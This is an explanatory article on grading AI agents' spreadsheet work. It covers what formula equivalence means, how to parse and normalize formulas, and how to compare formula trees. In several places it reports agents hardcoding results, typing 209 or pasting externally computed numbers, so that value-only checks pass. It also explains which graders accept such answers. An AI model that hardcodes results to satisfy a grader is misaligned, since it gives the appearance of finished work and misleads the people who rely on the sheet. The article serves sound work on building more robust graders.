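# Deciding whether two spreadsheet formulas are equivalent when grading agent work

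## What it means for two spreadsheet formulas to be equivalent

Two spreadsheet formulas are equivalent, roughly speaking, when they do the same job, even if they are written differently. This matters when grading an AI agent (a language model that operates software by itself over many steps). The agent fills a workbook with formulas, and a grader, usually a program, marks them against an answer key, a second workbook that holds the expected formulas. Two agents, like two competent people, rarely build the same sheet in the same way. Some differences between the agent's formulas and the key's are harmless, and some are mistakes. To separate them, whoever writes the grader must first decide what "the same" means, because several reasonable definitions give different marks to the same workbook.

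### Formulas, references and recalculation

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells with lettered columns and numbered rows, so B2 is the cell in column B and row 2. A cell holds either a typed value or a formula, which begins with an equals sign and computes a value. Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel* lists four things a formula can contain: functions such as SUM, operators such as * and +, constants, and references. A constant is a number or text typed directly into the formula. Microsoft's example of a formula with only constants is =30+70+110, whose result changes only if someone edits the formula. A reference names another cell, or a range of cells such as B2:B5, whose contents the formula uses.

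References behave in two ways when someone copies a formula or fills it down a column. A relative reference shifts with the formula: =A1 in cell B2 becomes =A2 in cell B3. An absolute reference, which carries dollar signs, stays where it is: =$A$1 remains =$A$1. (Mixed references such as A$1 fix only the row or only the column.)

When a typed value changes, the spreadsheet program recalculates. By default, Excel recomputes a formula only if the cells it depends on have changed, according to Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel*, so it needs a record of which cells depend on which. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation*, written for the 2013 version, gives an example in which B1 depends on A1 and C1 depends on B1. When A1 changes, Excel marks B1 and C1 as "dirty", then recomputes B1 before C1. Microsoft calls the record a dependency tree, but "dependency graph"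 is more exact because several formulas can read the same cell and their branches can meet again.

The dependency graph links cells to each other, while the formula tree shows the structure of a single formula. Functions and operators are the tree's branching points, and references and constants are its leaves. In the tree for =D6*(1+E1), the multiplication is at the top and has two branches. One ends at the reference D6, and the other leads to the addition, whose branches end at the constant 1 and the reference E1. The parentheses do not appear in the tree because they only put the addition below the multiplication.

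### One workbook, four ways to reach 209

In a small example order sheet, column B holds units, column C holds prices, and cell E1 holds a tax rate of 0.1. The answer key fills column D.

| Row | Units (B) | Price (C) | Key formula (D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | =B2*C2 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | =B3*C3 | 80 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | =B4*C4 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 2 | =B5*C5 | 60 |
| 6 (total) | | | =SUM(D2:D5) | 190 |
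| 7 (total with tax) | | | =D6*(1+E1) | 209 |

In the key, D2 contains =B2*C2, filled down to D5. The sheet has nine input cells, which hold typed values that formulas read: four unit counts, four prices and the tax rate. D2 to D6 are helper cells, which hold intermediate results used to compute D7.

Now three agents hand in their work, and all three show 209 in D7.

The first agent worked out the answer elsewhere and typed the number 209 into D7. This is a hardcode, a typed number where a formula belongs. The second followed the key everywhere except in D6, where it wrote =D2+D3+D5, leaving out row 4. The omission doesn't show in the total because row 4 has zero units. The third put =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)*(1+E1) into D7. SUMPRODUCT multiplies two ranges entry by entry and adds up the products, which is the same arithmetic as the key's column D and its total. Microsoft's *SUMPRODUCT function*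 gives a grocery list example in which =SUMPRODUCT(C2:C5,D2:D5) and the longhand =C2*D2+C3*D3+C4*D4+C5*D5 both come to $78.97. The third agent's formula uses the units and prices directly, so it gives the right answer whether or not the agent also filled in D2 to D6.

A grader that compares results on the workbook's data will find that the values match in all three cases. It has to change the inputs to tell them apart.

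| Change to the inputs | Key | Typed 209 | Row 4 left out | SUMPRODUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 209 | 209 | 209 | 209 |
| tax rate becomes 0.2 | 228 | 209 | 228 | 228 |
| units in row 4 become 5 | 253 | 209 | 209 | 253 |

Changing the tax rate exposes only the typed number. The omitted row doesn't affect the result until someone sells a unit of the product in row 4, because the key's result minus the second agent's result is B4 × C4 × (1 + E1). That difference is zero whenever the units or the price in row 4 is zero, whatever the other cells hold.

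### Wrong formulas with right values

In real agent work, a wrong formula can produce the right number even without a convenient zero like the one in the order sheet. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) had agents build whole financial workbooks. One task needed a Last Twelve Months figure for EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), which at each quarter is the sum over a window of four quarters. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude got the window wrong by one. The quarterly amounts were close together, so the agent arrived at the expected number by accident. A check on the number alone would have passed it, but the language model that graded the workbooks read the formulas and failed it. This is one anecdote, and the paper doesn't report how often such accidents occur. In another task, a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the agent pasted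 in correct numbers that it had computed outside the spreadsheet, as with the typed 209 but on a larger scale.

The only available counts come from spreadsheets built by people. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir, 2008) reports an audit of three large workbooks in the accounting department of an international company, with 78 sheets and 60,446 non-empty cells in all. The auditor confirmed every error with the person who had built the sheet. Of the 1,832 erroneous cells he found, 1,591 (87%) did not make any cell show a wrong value at the time, but were faults in the model that would produce wrong values when someone changed the data. Two thirds of the errors (1,222 cells) were constants where a formula belonged. According to the paper, these come about when a user sees a number that looks wrong, does not find the cause, and types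 the right number over the formula.

Much of the 87% comes from copying, since one bad formula filled down a column counts many times, and from one workbook that was still under construction and supplied 1,561 of the errors. Counting each distinct mistake once lowers the figure to 78% (85 of 109). These figures come from people at one company in 2001, so they aren't an estimate for agents, but they do suggest that correct values on today's data are weak evidence that a sheet is correct.

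Several benchmarks nevertheless score values. *Back to the Future* (2026), a benchmark for spreadsheet creation, compares the formulas' computed results so that equivalent expressions with the same output get full credit. A grader built this way never marks down a SUMPRODUCT formula in D7 for not being written as =D6*(1+E1).

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026), a set of 321 business tasks, also scores computed values. It reports the share of cells needing change whose values match the reference file, and the share of tasks in which every cell matches. Suppose it scored the order sheet, with D2 to D7 as the cells to fill. The agent that left out row 4 would match all six cells, while the agent that wrote only the SUMPRODUCT formula and left the helper cells empty would match one. The broken workbook would get full marks and the valid one would fail, only because the reference file happened to work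 in steps. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* lists part of this problem among its limitations, saying that exact matching may undercount solutions that mean the same thing but look different.

An accidental match is less likely when the grader uses more than one set of data. *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues), the earlier version of the benchmark, supplied 2,729 spreadsheets for 912 questions, about three for each, to test whether a solution also works on other data.

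### What "equivalent" can mean

In the strictest sense, **same text**, two formulas are equivalent when they match character by character. This is trivial to check but almost useless alone, because =D6*(1+E1) and =(D6*(1+E1)) count as different even though the extra parentheses change nothing.

Two formulas have the **same tree** if they have the same functions, operators, references and constants in the same arrangement. Spacing and needless parentheses don't affect the tree, but the order of the parts does, unless the grader normalizes it first. For example, =D6*(E1+1) and =D6*(1+E1) have different trees even though they do the same calculation. Two formulas are a structural match if their trees are the same after any normalization the grader applies.

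**Same result on every allowed input** leaves form behind. Write X for the set of inputs that the sheet is supposed to handle, and f(x) and g(x) for the results of the two formulas when the input cells hold x. The formulas are equivalent on the domain X if f(x) = g(x) for every x in X. This comes closest to what people mean by a correct formula. The domain belongs to the definition, and leaving it out causes trouble. Suppose someone types "n/a" as the price in row 4. The key's =B4*C4 then returns an error, #VALUE!, which travels down through D6 into D7. SUMPRODUCT treats non-numeric entries as zeros, so the third agent's D7 still shows 209. The two are equivalent if only numbers are allowed, and they are not if text is. (A few functions escape the definition. NOW and RANDBETWEEN can return a new value when no input has changed, so a formula that uses one may have no single f(x) to compare.)

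In the loosest sense, two formulas are equivalent if they give the **same result on the present data**. All three agents achieved this value match. This is the earlier definition with X reduced to a single point, the nine numbers currently in the sheet.

Each of these meanings implies the looser ones after it, provided that the present data lie in the domain and that the cells the formulas read are also equivalent. The workbook that leaves out row 4 fails the second condition. Its D7 contains =D6*(1+E1), exactly as in the key, but a cell it reads is wrong. A grader that compared only the final formula would pass this workbook, even under the strictest standard.

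A separate requirement, outside this order, is that the formulas **behave the same when someone copies them or edits the sheet**. For example, =D2+D3+D4+D5 and =SUM(D2:D5), entered in D6, agree for any numbers in those cells. But if someone inserts a row between rows 3 and 4, SUM expands to include the new cell and the chain of additions does not, according to Microsoft's *SUM function*. If someone deletes one of the rows, the additions return a #REF! error, while SUM adjusts. Neither formula includes a new row added outside the range, such as below row 5 in the order sheet.

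Two formulas can give the same result however the sheet is edited, but different results when copied. In D7, =D6*(1+E1) and =D6*(1+$E$1) always agree. If they are copied one cell to the right, the first refers to F1 for the tax rate, while the second still refers to E1. Yen and colleagues give the example of a column of dollar prices to be converted at an exchange rate in B1. The formula =B5*B1 is correct in its own row but wrong when copied to the rows below, because the reference to the rate moves down too. They add that a relative reference does no harm in a formula that is unlikely to be copied, and a grand total like D7 is plausibly such a formula.

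The table below lists the three agents' answers and three harmless-looking variants. The last column shows what happens if someone inserts a complete row, with units, a price and its own formula in column D, between rows 3 and 4.

| Changed cell | Same text | Same tree | Same result for all numbers | Same result now | Same after inserting a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D7 =(D6*(1+E1)) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
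| D7 =D6*(1+$E$1) | no | only if the tree ignores dollar signs | yes | yes | yes |
| D7 =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)*(1+E1) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| D6 =D2+D3+D4+D5 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| D6 =D2+D3+D5 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| D7 209 | no | no | no | yes | no |

The literature on spreadsheet auditing uses "equivalent" in another sense. Clermont and colleagues group a sheet's formulas by three degrees of likeness. Copy-equivalent formulas are identical, logically equivalent formulas differ only in constants and absolute references, and structurally equivalent formulas have the same operators in the same order, with any arguments. *A Toolkit for Scalable Spreadsheet Visualization* (2008) notes that each degree implies the next. These groups work well for spotting an odd cell in a regular column, but they would be poor criteria for grading. A grader using structural equivalence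 would accept =D2+D3+D5 in place of =D2+D3+D4, and one using logical equivalence would accept a typed-in tax rate of 0.1 in place of 0.2.

### Choosing a meaning

Marking by same text would reject all six answers in the table, including four that compute the right total for any numbers. Those four would be false rejections, or correct formulas marked wrong. Marking by the present data would accept all six, including the hardcode and the missing row, which would be false acceptances because those formulas are wrong. Equivalence for all numbers would accept the four correct formulas and reject the other two, as most people would want. But it is the only meaning in the table that a program cannot check directly, because nobody can try every combination of nine numbers. Graders that aim for it therefore rely on something easier to check, such as the tree or a handful of test inputs, and their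 marks include any errors that check produces.

The choice also depends on what the workbook is for. If a manager wants one figure for a memo, a hardcoded 209 is as good as a formula that returns 209. In the financial work that Yen and colleagues study, the analyst's superiors take over the finished model and try other growth rates and prices, so a sheet that is right only for today's inputs fails at its main purpose. For that work, how the sheet responds to changed inputs may deserve marks as well, but the grader's author has to decide whether a hardcode should fail an answer outright.

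The chosen rule has to be specific enough to decide individual cases. For the order sheet, one workable rule would allow any units and prices of zero or more and any tax rate from 0 to 1, exclude text, and compare only the result in D7. Under that rule, the SUMPRODUCT answer passes, while the typed number and the formula with the missing row fail.

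## Parsing formulas and normalizing cell references

Before a grader can check whether formulas are equivalent, it has to extract them from the two workbooks and convert them to a form it can compare. Most of this work is clerical, but mistakes in it cause wrong grades. A program that misreads a minus sign or overlooks a row the agent inserted will report errors in a correct sheet.

### Reading the stored formula

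An .xlsx workbook is a compressed bundle of text files in XML, a format that marks each piece of content with tags. Microsoft's *Working with Formulas* describes the two elements that matter for a formula cell: f contains the formula's text, and v contains the cached value, which is the result of the last calculation. In the order sheet, D7 would look like this:

```
<c r="D7">
  <f>D6*(1+E1)</f>
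  <v>209</v>
</c>
```

The formula text has no equals sign. If someone types 209 into a cell, that cell has only the v element, so a grader can spot a fully hardcoded cell without parsing any formulas.

The cached value may be missing or out of date. A program that writes a workbook may leave it out, and then the program that opens the file has to compute it. This happens with agents because some of them, including several that Yen and colleagues tested, build workbooks by writing and running code, and code libraries often don't calculate. The SheetJS library does not compute results automatically, according to its documentation page *Formulae*. The UniOffice library stores values, but UniDoc's *shared formulas* warns that some of them are wrong until Excel recalculates. A grader that needs values therefore has to recalculate the workbook first. Other tools lose the formulas instead. The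 Python library pandas, which many people use to load tables, keeps only each cell's value, according to *Excel Spreadsheet Analyzer* (Nassereldine, Chen and Xiong, 2022).

Filled columns need more care. When someone fills `=B2*C2` down from D2 to D5, the file may contain the formula only once:

```
<c r="D2"><f t="shared" ref="D2:D5" si="0">B2*C2</f><v>50</v></c>
<c r="D3"><f t="shared" si="0"/><v>80</v></c>
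```

Microsoft's *CellFormula Class*, which reproduces the ISO standard for the file format, calls D2 the master cell. D3 has no formula text, only the group number 0, so the reading program has to shift the master's references by D3's distance from D2. A grader that skipped this step would find no formula in D3, D4 or D5 and would reject three correct cells. Under the standard, a cell inside the block that isn't marked "shared" uses its own formula, while the cells above and below it still share the master's. If an agent fills the column and then overwrites D4 with `=B4+C4`, the grader must not give D4 the master's formula.

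Functions newer than the original file format usually have a prefix in the file. Excel displays XLOOKUP, but the file contains _xlfn.XLOOKUP, and some functions have longer prefixes. The easiest way to collect the exact spellings is to save a test workbook that uses each function and read the file back. The grader can then strip the prefixes before it compares function names. The file also uses English function names and commas between arguments, even if the user's copy of Excel displays German names and semicolons, so a formula copied from the screen can differ from the one in the file.

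### From text to tree

A tokenizer cuts the formula text into its smallest meaningful pieces. D6\*(1+E1) has seven: the two references, the constant, the two operators and the two parentheses. Some pieces are ambiguous on their own. LOG10 is a function if an opening parenthesis follows it, and otherwise it is the cell in column LOG and row 10. A comma usually separates a function's arguments, but it can also join two ranges into one reference. The parser then uses the parentheses and the operators' order of precedence to arrange the pieces in a tree:

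```
*
├── D6
└── +
    ├── 1
    └── E1
```

*XLSearch* (Kohlhase, Prodescu and Liguda, 2013) describes a formula parser for a search engine that finds spreadsheets by their formulas. The parser, generated with the open-source tool Antlr, handles operator precedence, nested formulas and references to other sheets, and converts a reference such as A5 into a pair of integers for the row and column. Writing such a parser is fairly routine, but it has to use Excel's operator precedence rather than that of the grader's programming language.

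Excel applies a leading minus sign before it calculates powers, so `=-2^2` returns 4. According to Microsoft's *Calculation operators and precedence in Excel*, the full order is references, negation, percent signs, powers, multiplication and division, addition and subtraction, text joining, and comparisons. Excel has worked this way since its first version, unlike the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, according to Microsoft's *Formula Returns Unexpected Positive Value*. In `=0-2^2`, however, the minus is a subtraction, which comes after the power, so the result is -4, as an answer in the forum thread *excel returns wrong value* (2018) explains. In another thread, *Excel wrong calculation* (2024), a user who had written expression parsers was surprised that `-5^2+25` comes to 50 in Excel but 0 in Matlab and Python.

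A grader that uses Python's operator precedence would reject some equivalent formulas and accept some that differ. If the key contains `=-B2^2`, the grader would reject an agent's `=(-B2)^2` because it would parse the two into different trees, even though they always give the same result in Excel. It would accept `=-(B2^2)`, which has the opposite sign. It would also misread repeated powers. Excel evaluates operators of equal precedence from left to right, so `=2^3^2` is 8 squared, or 64, whereas Python evaluates powers from right to left and gets 512.

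In a spreadsheet formula, the percent sign is an operator that divides by 100. The tree for `=D6*(1+10%)` has a percent operator above the constant 10, so it differs from the tree for `=D6*(1+0.1)` until the grader rewrites `10%` as `0.1`. In Python, the same sign gives the remainder of a division.

A space between two ranges is an operator that selects the cells they share. In Microsoft's example, `=SUM(B7:D7 C6:C8)`, the only shared cell is C7. In the order sheet, `=SUM(B2:C2 C2:C5)` returns 5, the price in C2. Deleting every space before parsing breaks such a formula, so the tokenizer should determine which spaces matter.

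### References as distances

Once the formula is a tree, the grader can normalize its references. In the usual A1 notation, the key's formulas in D2 to D5 have four different texts, although they are copies of one formula. R1C1 notation gives all four the same text. Koch, Hofer and Wotawa (2018), in *On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information*, define it by subtraction. If the formula is in cell c and refers to cell c′, the relative reference is

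R[row of c′ − row of c]C[column of c′ − column of c]

and a difference of zero drops out along with its brackets. From D2, the cell B2 is in the same row and two columns to the left (2 − 4 = −2), so it becomes RC[-2]. A number without brackets is an absolute position, so $E$1 becomes R1C5 wherever the formula is.

| Cell | A1 notation | R1C1 notation |
|---|---|---|
| D2 | `=B2*C2` | `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]` |
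| D3 | `=B3*C3` | `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]` |
| D4 | `=B4*C4` | `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]` |
| D5 | `=B5*C5` | `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]` |
| D6 | `=SUM(D2:D5)` | `=SUM(R[-4]C:R[-1]C)` |
| D7 | `=D6*(1+E1)` | `=R[-1]C*(1+R[-6]C[1])` |

Koch and colleagues call two cells copy-equivalent if their formulas are identical in R1C1 notation. The ISO standard uses the same test to decide when two cells contain the same formula and may share it. D2 to D5 pass this test, but they would also pass if the agent had filled the wrong formula, `=B2+C2`, down the column.

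R1C1 notation is easy to get slightly wrong. Koch and colleagues describe RC[-1] as the cell above, although by their own definition it is the cell to the left. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, translates `=C2*D2` in cell E2 as `=RC[-1]*RC[-2]`, which swaps the factors. The swap doesn't change the product, but a strict structural match would fail. A few test formulas with known translations should catch such errors.

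Cheng uses the notation to shorten descriptions of large sheets for a language model. One pattern for the range E2:E910 replaces 909 copied formulas. A grader can group cells the same way and report a repeated mistake once instead of 909 times.

R1C1 notation doesn't help when comparing two formulas for the same cell in an unchanged layout, because their R1C1 text matches exactly when their A1 references match, dollar signs included. It helps when the formulas are at different addresses, but it can also mislead. Suppose the key has `=B2*C2` in D2, which is `RC[-2]*RC[-1]` in R1C1 notation, and an agent adds a discount column between the prices and the line totals, moving the totals to column E. The correct formula in E2 is still `=B2*C2`, but its R1C1 form is now `RC[-3]*RC[-2]`, which doesn't match the key. The wrong formula `=C2*D2`, which multiplies price by discount, becomes `RC[-2]*RC[-1]`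 and does match.

### Sheet names, named ranges and tables

A reference can include the name of a sheet, as in Sheet1!B2. If the formula is on Sheet1 as well, the name is redundant, and Koch and colleagues include it only when the reference is to a different sheet. Nassereldine and colleagues write every reference as a triple of sheet, column and row. For a formula in A10 on Sheet1, they write B15 as (Void, 1, 5), meaning the same sheet, one column to the right and five rows down. Sheet2!D5 becomes ($Sheet2, 3, −5), with the other sheet's name kept as an absolute position. If the agent has renamed a sheet, the grader needs a list of which sheet corresponds to which. A grader that ignored sheet names would treat `=January!B2` and `=February!B2` as identical.

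Nassereldine and colleagues then replace each reference with a variable, turning `Average(B10:B20)/Sheet2!D10+C$2` into `Average(var0:var1)/var2+var3`, and record which position each variable stands for. A grader needs this record because without it, `=B2*C2` and `=B2*E1` both become `var0*var1`. Nassereldine and colleagues group cells only when both the expression and the positions match.

A named range is an alias for a range of cells. In Microsoft's example, SUM(FirstQuarterSales) replaces SUM(C20:C30). A name can also stand for a constant or a whole formula, so the grader should look up each name and substitute its definition. If an agent defines TaxRate as $E$1, `=D6*(1+TaxRate)` becomes `=D6*(1+$E$1)`. If TaxRate is defined as the constant 0.1 instead, the formula contains a hardcoded value that the name hides. If the definition has no dollar signs, the cell it refers to shifts with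 the cell that uses the name, so the grader has to resolve it separately for each formula.

Table references work similarly. If the agent turns rows 1 to 5 into an Excel table called Orders, `=SUM(Orders[Total])` adds the column headed Total, and the grader can replace the reference with D2:D5. The two formulas give the same result now but may not after someone adds an order, and a grader that has replaced the table reference can't detect that difference. In an example from Yen and colleagues, a fixed range covering three salespeople misses the $6,700 for a fourth added below them, while a table reference expands to include it.

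Whole-column references such as D:D also grow, but they take in every number in the column. If an agent leaves D6 and D7 empty and puts `=SUM(D:D)` in G2, it gets the correct 190, because SUM ignores the text in the header. With D6 and D7 filled as in the key, the same formula returns 589, because it adds both totals to the four lines. A grader can cut D:D down to the cells that contain data and compare those with the key's range. This accepts the answer in the empty layout and rejects it in the full one, but does not cover numbers that someone later types at the bottom of the column. Yen and colleagues advise against whole-column references, partly because they force the author to move other calculations out of the column. A grader can also misread the notation, because C7 means the whole seventh column in R1C1 notation but a single cell in A1 notation, as Sroka, Panasiuk and colleagues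 explain in *Translating Relational Queries into Spreadsheets* (2014).

References that use the OFFSET function can't always be normalized this way. `=SUM(OFFSET(D2,0,0,4,1))` starts at D2 and takes a block four rows high and one column wide, so it adds D2 to D5. A program could work out that range from the constants. But OFFSET's arguments can also be formulas, and then, as Sroka and colleagues note, nobody knows which cells it refers to until the spreadsheet calculates. In that case, the grader has to leave the pair of formulas undecided and test them on inputs.

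### When the agent has inserted a row

Agents often add a title row or a blank row, which moves every row below it down. Whether a reference in R1C1 notation stays the same depends on where the new row is. The table shows the reference to the tax rate in the formula for the total with tax.

| Agent's layout | Without dollar signs | With dollar signs |
|---|---|---|
| as in the key | R[-6]C[1] | R1C5 |
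| title row above everything | R[-6]C[1] | R2C5 |
| blank row above the total | R[-7]C[1] | R1C5 |

Adding a title row at the top of the sheet moves the formula and the tax rate together, so the tax rate's absolute position changes but its distance from the formula doesn't. Adding a blank row above the total moves only the formula, which changes the distance and leaves the tax rate's absolute position the same. A notation that records only absolute positions or only distances therefore can't match the references in both layouts.

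A sounder method is to match the cells first. The grader pairs each row of the agent's sheet with a row of the key, rewrites the agent's references with the key's row numbers, and then compares the formulas. The blank row above the total shifts the agent's rows down by one, so the agent's row 7 corresponds to the key's row 6, and the agent's row 8 to the key's row 7. The agent's `=D7*(1+E1)` in D8 becomes `=D6*(1+E1)` in D7, which matches the key's formula.

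The pairing has to rely on something other than position, most obviously labels. Nassereldine and colleagues name a column of cells after the text directly above it, and a row after the text to its left. Kohlhase and colleagues' program searches up and left from each block of formulas until it finds text that could be a heading. Neither system was made for grading, and a sheet with two rows labelled "Total" would need another rule.

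A grader should separately check rows that have no counterpart in the answer key. If the agent's total is `=SUM(D2:D6)`, a blank row 6 doesn't affect the total, but a delivery charge of 15 in that row raises it from 190 to 205. A grader that drops unmatched rows from the range would treat the two sheets the same way.

### Whether the dollar sign matters

Graders and researchers differ on whether dollar signs matter when comparing formulas. The marking script in Macquarie University's *CompareFormulas VBA Script Documentation* compares a student's formula with the answer character by character, ignoring dollar signs and extra spaces, and runs further checks on formulas that don't match. Yen and colleagues count a missing dollar sign as an error in some places but not in others.

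Suppose the order sheet task also asks for each line's tax in column F, and the agent writes a formula in F2 and fills it down one row.

| Cell | Filled from `=D2*E1` | Result | Filled from `=D2*$E$1` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | `=D2*E1` | 5 | `=D2*$E$1` | 5 |
| F3 | `=D3*E2` | 0 | `=D3*$E$1` | 8 |

The version without dollar signs goes wrong in F3 because it multiplies by the empty cell E2. If the key has `=D2*$E$1` and the grader ignores dollar signs, it accepts both versions in F2 but still catches the mistake in F3, where `D3*E2` doesn't match `D3*E1`. The grader misses this error only if it skips the filled cells, or if the agent has written a single row and someone fills the rest later.

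Keeping the dollar signs can also cause grading errors. An agent that builds the sheet with code may write each row's formula separately, with `=D2*E1` in F2 and `=D3*E1` in F3. Both formulas are correct for any inputs, but a grader that requires `$E$1` rejects them. It also rejects `=D2*E$1`, although filling down only requires fixing the row.

A missing dollar sign matters only if someone copies the formula, so Yen and colleagues argue that a grader that doesn't understand the context will flag valid references as errors. They consider this too hard to express in fixed rules and conclude that it needs a language model as judge. Their results for this criterion are mixed. They planted a wrong relative reference in each of two otherwise correct workbooks, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed both. It agreed with the human experts on all twelve real agent attempts, but these include cases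 where the references were correct. Two planted errors are too few to estimate how often the judge misses them, and a newer model may do better.

Fixed rules can also handle more cases than the argument suggests, because the answer key contains part of the context. If the key's formula fills F2 to F5, the grader can fill the agent's F2 formula down and check whether each copy refers to the right cells. `=D2*E1` fails this test, while `=D2*$E$1` and `=D2*E$1` pass. In D7 the key has a single formula, so there is nothing to fill and the grader can ignore the dollar signs. The grader can't tell from the key whether a later user will copy a formula that its author never copied. The agent that writes each row separately also fails the filling test. Its results are all correct, so this isn't a calculation error, but it may deserve a lower mark for robustness if other people will extend the sheet.

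### What each normalization removes and what it may hide

| Normalization | False rejections it removes | Real errors it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Expand shared formulas | Filled cells that look empty in the file | A cell that the agent overwrote, if the grader applies the master's formula to it |
| Parse instead of comparing text | Extra spaces and parentheses | A wrong sign or order of operations, if the parser's precedence isn't Excel's |
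| Strip function prefixes | _xlfn.XLOOKUP against XLOOKUP | A missing prefix that makes Excel show an error |
| Convert to R1C1 notation | The same formula at another address | `=C2*D2` in a sheet with an extra column, which keeps the pattern but reads the wrong cells |
| Drop or match sheet names | Sheet1!B2 against B2, and renamed sheets | A link to the wrong sheet, if the grader drops every name |
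| Replace names with their definitions | TaxRate against $E$1 | A definition without dollar signs, if the grader resolves it only once |
| Replace table references with ranges | Orders[Total] against D2:D5 | A fixed range that will miss new rows |
| Cut whole columns to the filled cells | D:D against D2:D5 | A total that will include numbers typed lower in the column |
| Match rows after an insertion | Formulas below a title or blank row | A number in the new row that should not be in the total |
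| Drop dollar signs | $E$1 against E1 in a formula that nobody copies | `=D2*E1` in a formula that someone later fills down |

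## Comparing formula trees

Once both formulas use the same names for the same cells, the grader can compare them. The simplest methods check only the formulas' form, and they differ in how much of it they check. Other methods first rewrite both formulas to remove harmless differences.

### Exact text and identical trees

An exact-text comparison rejects a formula for any difference in text, even an unnecessary pair of parentheses. Graders that use it often add a list of accepted answers. Macquarie University's script, for example, also compares a student's formula with any alternative answers and common mistakes the teacher has entered. *Measuring spreadsheet skills* (Liberatore, 2026) describes textbook exercises that mark formulas as text and accept all the common variations.

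A list is enough when people have few natural ways to write the answer. One of Liberatore's exercises is to sum 35 to 63 cells, and hardly anyone would type that many plus signs. But the order sheet has only four line totals, so an agent might well add them one by one. D2, D3, D4 and D5 can be put in 24 orders, and each order can be grouped in five ways, such as `(D2+D3)+(D4+D5)`, which makes 120 trees, not counting any that use SUM.

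To compare two trees, a program starts at the top of both and checks that they have the same function or operator and the same number of branches. It then repeats the check on each pair of branches, from left to right, until it reaches the leaves. The order of the branches matters, so the program treats the 120 ways of adding four cells as 120 different answers.

Chen, Maniatis and colleagues (2021) used this kind of strict score for *SpreadsheetCoder*, an early neural model that predicted a cell's formula from the table around it. A prediction counted as correct only if it was identical to the formula already in the spreadsheet, and 42.51% of predictions passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score "could be an underestimate of the semantic equivalence", since reordering the ranges inside a SUM, for instance, doesn't change the result. They kept it because they found equivalence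 hard to define across the hundred or so operators in their data, and because testing a formula on other inputs would have required other spreadsheets that call for the same formula.

An experiment with scripts gives a rough idea of how many correct answers an exact comparison can miss. *InstructExcel* (Payan, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) had models write short programs that operate Excel. When GPT-4 saw similar examples first, 15% of its scripts matched the reference exactly, but the researchers judged that 57% did what the user had asked. The gap would probably be narrower for formulas, because many of the requests left details open, such as the position of a chart legend.

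### Sketches

A sketch is a formula with some of its leaves blanked out. Chen and colleagues replace every cell reference with the same placeholder and keep the functions, operators and constants. With each operator written before its arguments, the sketch of the key's D7 is:

```
* RANGE + 1 RANGE
```

Two formulas match if their sketches are identical, so a wrong formula can match the correct one. For example, `=E1*(1+D6)` has the same sketch as the correct formula but gives 19.1 instead of 209. Similarly, `=SUM(D2:D4)` has the same sketch as `=SUM(D2:D5)` but leaves out a row.

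Of the predictions that Chen and colleagues scored, 57.41% had the right sketch, but about a quarter of those had different cell references from the original formula. Some of these differences may have been harmless reorderings, but the sketch alone doesn't show which. About 85% of the sketches had only two or three symbols, like SUM RANGE, and formulas with quite different purposes can share a sketch that short.

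One of Payan and colleagues' scores blanks out more, replacing ranges, numbers and other parameters with placeholders. This raises the share of matches for the same GPT-4 scripts from 15% to 41.5%. In a workbook, it would let a formula with a wrong constant pass, as the logical equivalence used in auditing does.

They also used a sketch match for conditional formatting rules, which change the look of cells that meet a condition. GPT-4's rules matched the reference sketch in 63.4% of cases but produced the same formatting in 73.3%, so at least 9.9% of the rules worked on the data despite having a different sketch. Formulas have the same problem. `=D2+D3+D4+D5` and `=SUM(D2:D5)` have different sketches, so a sketch match can reject a valid formula, and it can also accept one with wrong references.

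Sketches are more useful for describing a mistake. The model in *SpreadsheetCoder* predicts the sketch and then fills in the ranges, so the two scores show which stage went wrong. A grader could likewise report that an agent chose the right function but the wrong cells.

*ExceLint* (2019), a tool for finding errors in spreadsheets, compares only the references in formulas. It represents `=A1+B1` in cell C1 as two arrows, one from C1 to A1 and one from C1 to B1. This matches additions with SUM formulas over the same cells, but it also matches `=A1+B1` with `=A1*B1`, which has the same two arrows.

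### Canonical forms

A canonical form is one agreed way to write formulas that differ only in certain harmless respects. The grader rewrites both formulas in this form, then compares their trees as before.

For arithmetic, the rewriting can start with function synonyms. `PRODUCT(B2,C2)` becomes `B2*C2`, `POWER(B2,2)` becomes `B2^2`, and `SUM(D2:D5)` becomes `D2+D3+D4+D5`. Next, the grader turns subtraction into adding a negative and division into multiplying by a reciprocal, so that the terms and factors can be reordered without changing the result. `=B2/4*C2` and `=B2*C2/4` both become a product of B2, C2 and 1/4. `=B5-B2-B3` and `=B5-(B2+B3)` both become B5 + (−1)×B2 + (−1)×B3 after the grader distributes the −1 over the parentheses.

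The grader then flattens nested sums and products, so that a sum inside another sum becomes a single plus sign with more branches. Finally, it sorts the branches of each sum and product, for example alphabetically. If an agent writes `=SUM(D4:D5)+(D3+D2)` in D6, the steps are:

```
SUM(D4:D5)+(D3+D2)
(D4+D5)+(D3+D2)        replace SUM
+(D4, D5, D3, D2)      flatten
+(D2, D3, D4, D5)      sort
```

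The key's `=SUM(D2:D5)` ends in the same place, and so do all 120 ways of adding the four cells.

Sorting must start at the leaves and work upwards, because the order of two branches depends on what they contain. *Verifying Data Constraint Equivalence in FinTech Systems* (2023) does this with a standard method, the AHU algorithm, on conditions that financial data must satisfy. The program gives every leaf a code, then builds the code for each branching point by sorting and combining the codes below it. If the codes at the top match, the trees are the same apart from the order of their branches. The program must leave branches unsorted where their order affects the meaning. The paper allows the two sides of = and ≠ to swap, but not those of other comparisons, since B2<C2 and C2<B2 mean different things.

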